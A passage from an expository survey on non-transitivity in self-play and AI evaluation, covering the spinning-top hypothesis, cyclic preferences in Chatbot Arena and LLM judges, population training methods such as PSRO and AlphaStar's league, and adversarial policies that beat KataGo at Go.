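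Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not establish the spinning top shape. The proof does not measure how skilled the strategies are or show that cycles become less common near the top. The researchers place these strategies in the middle by arguing informally that a player trying neither to win nor to lose should be better than one trying to lose and worse than one trying to win.

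They do offer one calculation that bears on the narrowing. For Tic-Tac-Toe players that look only a certain number of moves ahead, they worked out how long a cycle the theorem guarantees. The guaranteed length fell quickly as the players looked further ahead. This makes sense, because a player that sees a forced win will take it and cannot use the move to send a message. But cycles longer than the theorem guarantees may still exist.

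#### The layered-game model

Czarnecki and colleagues work out what the shape would mean for training with a simplified model that sorts all of a game's strategies into layers. Every strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it, and cycles occur only within a layer. The layers get larger from the bottom up to the largest one, then get smaller toward the top.

In this model, a learner that beats its last version can never drop to a lower layer, but it can stay in the same one. If that layer contains three strategies that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, the learner can cycle through them forever. If the layer contains only one strategy, the next version that beats it must come from a higher layer. Wins over the last version are therefore good evidence of progress only where layers are small, which is why Czarnecki and colleagues recommend training against a varied population.

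Real games do not divide so neatly. To measure them, Czarnecki and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium among all the sampled strategies and group the strategies it uses into the first "Nash cluster". They then remove that cluster and repeat the process on the rest. A large cluster means an agent at that level needs many different strategies to avoid being exploited. They also prove that each cluster as a whole at least ties every later one, though a single member may still lose to a strategy in a later cluster.

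### Tests of the shape

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the hypothesis on StarCraft II and eight small board games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, and two board sizes each of Go and Quoridor, a wall-building game. Even Tic-Tac-Toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, so they sampled about 1,000 programs for each board game. Most of the programs searched ahead to different depths, and some were designed to lose.

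All nine games had the expected shape, but some other games did not. In Colonel Blotto, where each player divides a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing with skill, because the best players have to mix many plans. A very simple form of poker seemed to behave the same way, which suggests the hypothesis may be less reliable when players hide information.

Some of the shape may also come from the samples. The programs that tried to lose helped create the narrow bottom. The boards were small enough for a deep search to come close to perfect play, which leaves little room for variety at the top.

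The StarCraft data came from about 900 agents that DeepMind trained for its AlphaStar program. Each new agent learned to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents lost to almost all the others. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) ran a separate test on human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, using more than a billion records from two online chess sites. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles were greatest at middling ratings, where most players are; the largest group was rated between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues conclude that cycles hold people back at this level. The overlap is weak evidence for that, because such sites usually give all newcomers the same starting rating, which would crowd players together anyway.

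The most direct evidence about self-play comes from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a spinning-top structure in human games and non-transitivity among the versions that an AlphaZero-style program produced during self-play. Cycles can therefore occur in a real training run, even in a board game with no hidden information. Cycles were most common among players with average win rates between 40 and 60 per cent.

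Arithmetic explains part of that concentration. To belong to a three-way cycle, a player needs one opponent it beats and one it loses to. Against 100 opponents, a player that beats 50 has 2,500 such pairs, while a player that beats 95 has 475. So in almost any game that has cycles, the count of three-way cycles would tend to be highest for mid-strength players. Nash clusters do not depend on this count, so they are better evidence.

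The evidence that cycles exist among ordinary players is stronger than the evidence that they disappear among the best ones. Superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents that much weaker players can beat, which is a cycle far above ordinary skill.

### Tasks without an opponent

A cycle can arise only if an agent's result depends on which agent it is compared with. A fixed test removes that dependence. Suppose several theorem-proving programs attempt the same 1,000 theorems and a proof checker counts the valid proofs. The margin between two programs is the difference between their totals, so this is a transitive game by definition. Balduzzi and colleagues note that ordinary optimisation, where an agent tries to raise a score, is a special case of their framework.

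If each new program proves more of the 1,000 theorems than the last, it also proves more than every earlier version. A program may forget some theorems while it learns others, and it may stop improving, but it cannot keep beating its last version on this test and end up no better than an earlier one.

Relative scoring can bring cycles back even with a proof checker. Suppose three programs all prove the same three theorems and the shorter proof wins.

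| Program | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 | Theorem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 page | 2 pages | 3 pages | 6 pages |
| B | 2 pages | 3 pages | 1 page | 6 pages |
| C | 3 pages | 1 page | 2 pages | 6 pages |

A beats B on two theorems out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Their total lengths are equal, so the cycle comes entirely from turning the lengths into wins and losses. Zheng and colleagues used a similar conversion to calculate Elo ratings for single-player video games, so those ratings could in principle hide cycles too.

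Self-play with a proposer and a solver lies between these cases. The checker's verdict on each proof does not depend on any opponent, but the proposer determines which theorems the solver sees. A solver could get better at the current theorems while getting worse at earlier ones, and this would show up in its score on a fixed set of theorems but not in its success rate during training. Balduzzi and colleagues leave out games in which the players have different roles because these are much harder to analyse, so their decomposition does not directly cover this setup.

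The same distinction applies to a system that builds its own successor. Improvements can form a cycle if developers ask only whether people or a judge prefer each successor to its predecessor, but they cannot form one on a fixed measure, such as the computing power a successor needs to train a model to a given accuracy.

### Preferences between language models

Proof checkers can't verify much of what language models produce, so developers often compare answers instead. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users see answers to their question from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same kind of formula as Elo, to turn these votes into a single score for each language model. This assumes that preferences between models are transitive.

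*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact condition for a single score per model to fit the match results perfectly. The log-odds of the matches, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, must add up to zero around every loop of models. The three-version example fails this condition because its loop contains two wins by the same margin and a draw.

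Xing then examined 15,001 votes on 32 models, leaving out ties. The cyclic part was 4.2 per cent of the total, measured in squared log-odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and more than 3.5 per cent only one time in twenty. The cycles in human votes are therefore real but small. By the same measure, the three-version example is 67 per cent cyclic if each match has the same number of votes. Xing cautions that the cycles in human votes may come from combining many people's votes on many questions, since a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent.

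A single score can mislead even without a cycle of wins. In another of Xing's examples, model A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by five times as much. The large win over C raises B's average, so B scores higher than A even though A beats B. If A were the new version of B, the leaderboard would make the new version look worse than the old one.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, found a distortion that affects new versions in particular. When two versions of the same model were compared, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as their scores predicted, so a predicted win rate of 55 per cent became 57 per cent, and a predicted 70 per cent became 76 per cent. For different sizes of one generation, the factor was 1.26. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7 per cent of its decisive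 votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

This is probably because closely related models differ in only a few ways, so voters focus on those differences. The larger Llama model leads by about 105 Elo points in direct votes, but by about 73 when the lead is estimated from results against other models. A company that added up each release's wins over the previous one would therefore tend to overestimate its progress against everyone else. This is a milder version of the mistake in the three-version example.

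The order of the models is much more stable. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the leaderboard hardly changed. Statistical models designed to capture cycles predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores did. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) likewise finds that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from Chatbot Arena, although the preferences broke stricter rules of ordering.

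Language models are less consistent when they act as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) took sets of three models and had a judge compare their answers to each instruction in pairs. The judge's preferences formed a cycle on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions when the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and on 21 to 23 per cent when it was the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Three coin flips would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to guessing. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of its preferences changed when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

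Xu and colleagues found no outright cycles among 20 models once they averaged win rates over many instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. But when they ranked the models by win rate against a single baseline and then changed the baseline, only 20 per cent of the models kept the same position throughout. Ranking models against one fixed opponent rules out cycles, but the ranking depends on which opponent is chosen.

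Both judges are old by current standards, but *Who can we trust?* (2026) still describes cycles as pervasive when language models compare answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that neither random variation around a single ranking nor the wording or order of the prompts could explain the inconsistencies in models' own preferences.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found the most cycles when the three models were close in quality. Successive versions of a model in training are usually close in quality, so a judge's preferences are least consistent when it compares each version with the last.

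## What does a diverse population of opponents or tasks add?

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies because the learner only has to beat its latest version and may forget how to beat earlier ones. The obvious remedy is to keep the earlier versions and train against them too. This prevents some of the cycling, but it is less clear whether it also helps the learner improve further.

### Fictitious play

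George Brown proposed the first such method, fictitious play, in 1951. Each new version is a best reply to the average of all the earlier ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes this average as an opponent that picks one earlier version at random before each game and plays as that version throughout.

Suppose version 1 plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, so version 2 plays paper. In plain self-play, version 3 would play scissors. In fictitious play, version 3 faces rock half the time and paper half the time. Scissors only breaks even against that mixture, while paper wins half the games and draws the rest, so version 3 plays paper again. For version 4, paper and scissors are equally good. If it picks scissors, versions 5 and 6 will play scissors too. Each of the six versions still loses every game to the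 right opponent, but an opponent that faces one of the six at random can gain an average of at most a sixth of a point per game.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the mixture falls towards zero as versions are added. The latest version alone has no such guarantee, so developers must either deploy the whole mixture or train another network to imitate it. The method can also be slow, because each version needs its own reinforcement learning run and shifts the average less than the one before.

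### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives a hopeless early version as much weight as a strong recent one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), that can choose the weights. It starts with a policy that plays at random and then repeats three steps:

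1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mixture of the policies. This is often a Nash equilibrium of the small game in which a player's only choice is which policy to use.
3. Train a new policy against that mixture and add it to the population.

PSRO becomes fictitious play when it weights its policies equally, and an older method called double oracle when it uses equilibrium weights. Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors with three policies. If it starts with rock, it first adds paper, the best reply. The equilibrium of those two is paper alone, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is an equal mix, which no policy beats.

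Lanctot and colleagues point out that this example is also the worst case, because the method had to list every strategy in the game. They warn that policies trained against an equilibrium may play badly in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. Their own version therefore gives every policy in the population at least a small share of the games.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on rules that calculate the mixture only from results within the population. For any such rule and any number of strategies *N*, there is a game with *N* strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all *N* first. This is true even of some games where the equilibrium uses only *S* strategies and a rule with access to the whole game would need at most *S* + 2 additions. Results within a population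 can therefore be a poor guide to which strategies it lacks.

Zhang and colleagues suggest training several candidates each round and estimating how exploitable the population's best mixture would be if each candidate were added separately. They then add the candidate that lowers this estimate the most, along with the opponent trained to exploit the mixture during that test. In their experiments, this method approached equilibrium with fewer additions than earlier forms of PSRO. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary games.

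### Measuring useful diversity

A population can contain many different policies that are all bad in different ways. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore defined "effective diversity", which counts only differences that affect results among the policies in the population's equilibrium:

*d* = Σᵢⱼ *pᵢ pⱼ* max(*f*(*i*, *j*), 0)

Here *pᵢ* is the weight of policy *i* in the equilibrium and *f*(*i*, *j*) is policy *i*'s average margin against policy *j*. In rock-paper-scissors each weight is 1/3 and there are three winning match-ups, so *d* = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves *d* unchanged. If one policy beats all the others, *d* is zero.

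To increase this quantity, Balduzzi and colleagues trained each policy in the equilibrium only against the policies it already beat or tied. If every policy instead worked on its weaknesses, as a player normally would, the population would become less varied. For example, training rock to do better against paper makes it more like scissors.

In their two resource-allocation games, this method produced stronger populations than fictitious play or ordinary PSRO, and plain self-play came last. Part of the method's advantage over self-play arose because the researchers compared a whole population with a single final agent. When they kept every version that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed both fictitious play and ordinary PSRO in one of the games, Colonel Blotto.

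Balduzzi and colleagues also describe how their method can fail. If every policy has its own particular weakness, the method can keep finding strategies that each work against only one opponent. Measured diversity then keeps rising while the population fills with narrow specialists. A steady supply of new strategies is therefore weak evidence of growing general skill.

### How large the population must be

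Czarnecki and colleagues worked out how many opponents are enough in their layered model, in which cycles occur only within a layer. Their Proposition 3 concerns a population of fixed size in which, at each step, a new strategy that beats every current member replaces an old member. If at least one member is above the widest layer, the population is certain to reach the top layer as long as it is at least as large as the strongest layer in which it has a member. (The paper calls this the "lowest" layer because it numbers the layers from the top.) If all the members are below the widest layer, the guarantee requires a population at least as large as that layer.

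In the proof, a newcomer cannot come from below the strongest occupied layer, because it would lose to the member already there. Suppose that layer contains only rock, paper and scissors, and the population consists of rock and two older, weaker strategies. Paper beats all three members, so it joins and the oldest member leaves. The population now contains both rock and paper. No strategy in the layer beats both, because scissors loses to rock, so the next newcomer must come from a higher layer. The proof requires the oldest members to leave first, because a population that always discarded its newest member could cycle forever.

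The number of opponents this guarantee requires depends heavily on where training starts. If Go fitted the model, its cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies would lie in a single layer, and no computer could hold a population that large. A program that starts above the widest layer needs fewer opponents, and the number falls further as the program improves. In a game without cycles, one opponent is enough, as in ordinary self-play.

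The proposition explains why populations can work, but developers cannot use it to choose a population size. They would have to search the whole game tree to measure the layers, and anyone able to do that could calculate perfect play directly.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested the idea on the programs they had sampled from real games. They started with a population of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which varied by game, training reached the best programs in almost every case. In the purely cyclic disc game, no population size helped.

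### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

DeepMind used a population on a very large scale for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. They then created a "league" of twelve learning agents with three different jobs:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against themselves and against past members of the league. They met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
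- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to the network that imitated humans, so they would keep finding new ways to attack. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips, and the league accumulated almost 900 saved players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated human players. The agents played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study them for weaknesses.

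A smaller experiment, with one map and one race, compared ways of choosing opponents for the main agents.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version (average over training) |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

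Agents trained by self-play were almost as strong by Elo as those trained by the best method, but they forgot how to beat some of their past versions. Agents trained by fictitious play forgot less, but they were nearly 400 Elo points weaker after the same amount of training. Splitting the games between current and past opponents kept the speed of self-play and avoided most of the forgetting.

Adding exploiters, which are opponents trained to find faults, improved the main agents more than training against old copies alone. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to an expected score of about 84 per cent against the agents trained without exploiters.

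But human data made an even larger difference. Without it, the agent reached only 149 Elo, below the game's "very easy" built-in bot. StarCraft strategies can require thousands of correct steps before they give an advantage, so random exploration rarely finds them. The league refined and combined strategies that came largely from people.

OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, used a much simpler mixture of opponents. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) had the latest policy play itself in 80 per cent of games and older policies in the other 20 per cent. The program trained for 180 days over ten months and beat the world champions 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, though 29 teams beat it at least once.

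OpenAI Five shows that a very difficult game may not need an elaborate league, though it played a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of the 117 heroes. Its results do not show how much the older opponents mattered. Berner and colleagues say that experiments on this scale were too expensive to test every design choice separately.

### Self-play without a population

In 2022, DeepMind reached expert level at Stratego without keeping a population. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and can't see the types of the opponent's pieces, so good play requires bluffing, and plain self-play is prone to cycles. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, changed the reward instead of the opponents. Their program, DeepNash, subtracts a penalty from a player's reward for each move *a*:

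η log(π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*))

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the current policy gives to the move, π_ref(*a*) is the probability under a fixed reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent gets the same amount as a bonus, so the game stays zero-sum. The penalty grows as a policy moves away from the reference, which makes the two players converge to a stable point instead of circling it. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

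Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. They start with a reference that chooses heads 99.9 per cent of the time. Training first settles with one player choosing heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the other 26.3 per cent. They prove that repeating the process leads to the equilibrium in simple games like this one.

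DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, and took third place in the platform's all-time rankings. It also won more than 97 per cent of its games against existing Stratego programs, none of which it had played against in training.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, went further with a program called Ataraxos. At first it learns in large steps with a strong penalty, and then it reduces both together. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial attempts had cost millions. Ataraxos succeeded partly because it runs a search before each move, which DeepNash did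 not do.

Rudolph and colleagues tested whether such results depend on specially designed algorithms. They compared population methods with ordinary policy gradients, which make an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Policy gradient methods usually include a bonus for keeping some randomness, which has a steadying effect similar to that of DeepNash's penalty. The comparison covered 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. After careful tuning, the policy gradients did best overall. A neural version of fictitious play sometimes matched them, while PSRO mostly did poorly.

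This is good evidence that earlier comparisons underrated simple self-play, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from populations. Four of the five games were similar, and the study included only the original version of PSRO. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, which especially handicaps methods that must train one opponent after another. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving.

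*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) adds some theoretical support. It proves that a policy-gradient method can approach the equilibrium of a game with such a penalty. The guarantee covers the best version produced during training, which may not be the last.

The most direct recent challenge to the use of populations comes from Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent only against a copy of its current self, without human games, for seven days on four graphics processors. The agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program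 that had used human games and a population of three models.

Older versions influenced this agent, though not as opponents. The network that played in public was a running average of roughly the last thousand versions. Once training was well under way, its advantage over the latest version alone averaged 65 Elo points. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves skills against opponents that the current version no longer meets. They did not test whether adding a population of opponents would have made the agent stronger.

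These results make it hard to argue that self-play needs a population to reach superhuman skill. AlphaStar's experiment is still the best evidence that exploiters can help, since its agents improved with them even though they were already penalized for straying from human play. But neither approach changes the game, so once a population contains a mixture that nobody can exploit, new opponents can help it exploit weak players more but cannot make it any safer against the strongest.

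### Changing the task

New tasks could let an agent keep learning after it runs out of useful opponents. Even the Generals.io agent needed some variation in its tasks. Starting from random play, it almost never captured the enemy base on a full-sized map, so it had nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues first placed the two bases 2 to 6 steps apart, then widened the gap in stages to between 17 and 28. The agent moved to the next stage when it won 60 per cent of its games against a random player. People chose these stages in advance, whereas other projects let a program generate the tasks.

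In 2019, Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which trains agents to control simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, with one agent for each course. POET makes new courses by altering old ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. It also regularly tests agents on one another's courses and, when another agent does better than a course's current one, replaces the current one with a copy of the better agent. POET solved some courses that the same learning method could not solve when trained on them from scratch, so skills from one course helped on others.

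POET created new courses by altering existing ones, but novelty eventually slowed because its generator could combine only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground. In a 2020 follow-up, *Enhanced POET*, the original system's count of new, solved courses levelled off, while a version with a more flexible terrain generator, which people had written, kept finding more. POET also produced specialists for particular courses, so its success is little evidence of whether a single agent can handle unfamiliar ones.

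In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, each team changed the task for the other. Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, but rewarded neither for using objects. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then locked the ramps away, so the seekers found a way to ride on top of boxes, and finally the hiders locked the boxes too.

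This sequence took hundreds of millions of games and ended after six main stages of strategy and counter-strategy. The physics and objects stayed the same, which limited what either team could invent. Baker and colleagues then trained the agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world, including counting objects and building shelters. Experience of hide-and-seek helped modestly on some of them.

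DeepMind's XLand varied the worlds, the goals and the other players together. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 simulated 3D worlds. The system kept adjusting which tasks it offered so that they were neither too easy nor too hard. Training ran for five generations, and each new generation began by learning from the previous one's best agent. The final agents made progress on nearly all the unseen test tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

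A later DeepMind agent, AdA, learned to adapt during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that it could work out an unfamiliar XLand task over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. Larger networks and a wider range of training tasks improved this ability. AdA is the strongest of these examples of a general agent, because practice on many tasks made it faster at learning new ones. But the unfamiliar tasks still used XLand's physics and kinds of goal, and its skill at adapting did not extend to designing a better task generator or learning algorithm.

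## Do superhuman game agents still have weaknesses?

Varied opponents and tasks are meant partly to remove weaknesses that an agent's usual opponents never expose. By 2022, even professionals almost never beat the best Go programs, but at least one of these programs still had such a weakness. KataGo was the strongest program with public code, and it learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Researchers then built an agent that beat KataGo almost every time, even though the agent played Go very badly.

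### Training an opponent for one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, an agent built only to beat one particular opponent. They froze KataGo so that it couldn't adapt, and the adversary learned from its own moves in games against it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so they trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

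The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power spent on KataGo. The attack worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired program playing without search. It also won 973 of 1,000 games against the ordinary version with 4,096 search steps per move, which is far more search than KataGo needs to outplay the best humans. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games with 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

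A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary first places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, though someone who had played Go for a few months might have seen how to save it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

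Wang and colleagues call this agent the "cyclic" adversary because of the ring of stones. The adversary is also part of a cycle of strategies like rock-paper-scissors, but the name does not refer to that.

### A strategy cycle above human level

A novice on the research team beat the adversary. It also played more than 2,300 public games on a Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary therefore loses to ordinary amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats people. Against people, the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. This may have weakened it, though Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much.

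The case shows how far an agent's strength against its usual opponents (average strength) can differ from its strength against the opponent best suited to beat it (worst-case strength). On the Elo scale, winning 97.3 per cent of games implies a lead of about 620 points, so a rating based only on games against KataGo would rank this beginner as the strongest Go player in the world. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 search steps is at least (973 − 27)/1,000, or about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

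People can also use the attack. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on the server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

This fits poorly with the spinning top hypothesis, which predicts few cycles at KataGo's level. In its layered model, KataGo, an amateur and the adversary would all have to share a layer. Nash clustering of these three players also puts them all in the first cluster if each wins almost every game against the next, because their equilibrium is then close to an equal mix. KataGo's superhuman results therefore did not guarantee that it was above the wide part of the top, where cycles are common.

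The hypothesis could still hold in a weaker form. KataGo is far from perfect play, so the top may narrow at a level that no program has reached. The clusters also depend on which players are in the pool. An expert who knows the attack would beat all three players and form the first cluster alone.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting about 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the new network when it played without search, and none of 400 when it searched 1,600 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions. It won 188 of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, still by capturing rings. As it adapted to the new network, its win rate against the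 old KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

The first was more of Wu's training. After a year of it, one new adversary still won with rings. Another exploited a different flaw. KataGo gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stopped it from taking stones back. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May 2024 the first adversary's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent and the second's from 91 per cent to zero, but a third adversary beat the new version with larger rings.

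The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, a copy of KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved copy. This resembles AlphaStar's use of exploiters, but with only one exploiter at a time. The final copy of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary in the series, but lost many games to the next one. It was also weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 per cent of its games to the original KataGo.

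The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design first used for recognising images.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
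| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had little training and its adversary had already trained at length against KataGo. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round program in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096.

There is little evidence about newer versions. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The deciding game was a calm contest for territory, so it provides little evidence about the ring flaw. A month later the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs with messy, foolish-looking moves, even when the programs get a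 nine-stone head start. His remark, reported in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), matches the published attack, but it is not a test of a particular version. The 2024 experiments are stronger evidence, though later training may have made KataGo harder to beat.

### Missing experience or a faulty network?

The flaw may have survived because self-play never reached the positions that would have corrected it. Rings are rare in normal games, and a copy of KataGo misjudges them the same way KataGo does. If both players treat a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so the network never trains on a loss caused by this mistake.

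The passing trick supports this explanation. After its last move in those games, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network of the same kind predicted the results accurately, so such networks can learn to judge these positions if their training includes them.

The other explanation is a flaw in the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board mainly by combining information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that information travels around a ring and returns to its starting point without the network detecting the loop. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring much safer than it is. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that changing one stone to break a ring could greatly alter KataGo's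 evaluation, even when the change hardly affected the game.

The vision transformer tested this idea because it can relate distant points on the board directly. It still lost to ring attacks, and even the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games against it without further training. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause and that self-play is a likely cause, although a much deeper transformer or another design might do better.

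A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, suggested instead that the attacks delay the capture until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee. This fits some of the evidence. When KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, its fatal mistake came an average of about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when it searched much less. But Wang and colleagues also took the last winnable position from each of five games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion search steps, and it chose a losing move every time. Distance alone is unlikely to explain these failures. The network guides KataGo's search, so if it badly misjudges a ring, it can steer the search away from moves that would prevent the capture.

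Self-play probably explains why the flaw lasted so long without correction. It explains less well why the flaw kept returning after more than a year of training on ring positions, even though a person can learn the defence from a short explanation. That failure has more to do with how the network generalises from examples. The experiments don't fully separate the two causes, because every program tested learned by self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying population methods such as PSRO, or DeepNash's approach, to see whether those find and remove such flaws.

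### Rare failures in language models

Language models also fail at tasks that look easy compared with the hardest ones they can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on all four tries, the average fell to 86 per cent.

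These errors cluster in particular families. A family requires sixteen correct answers, so if a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61 per cent, of families. The actual figure is much higher. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. Extra search likewise only partly protected KataGo. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

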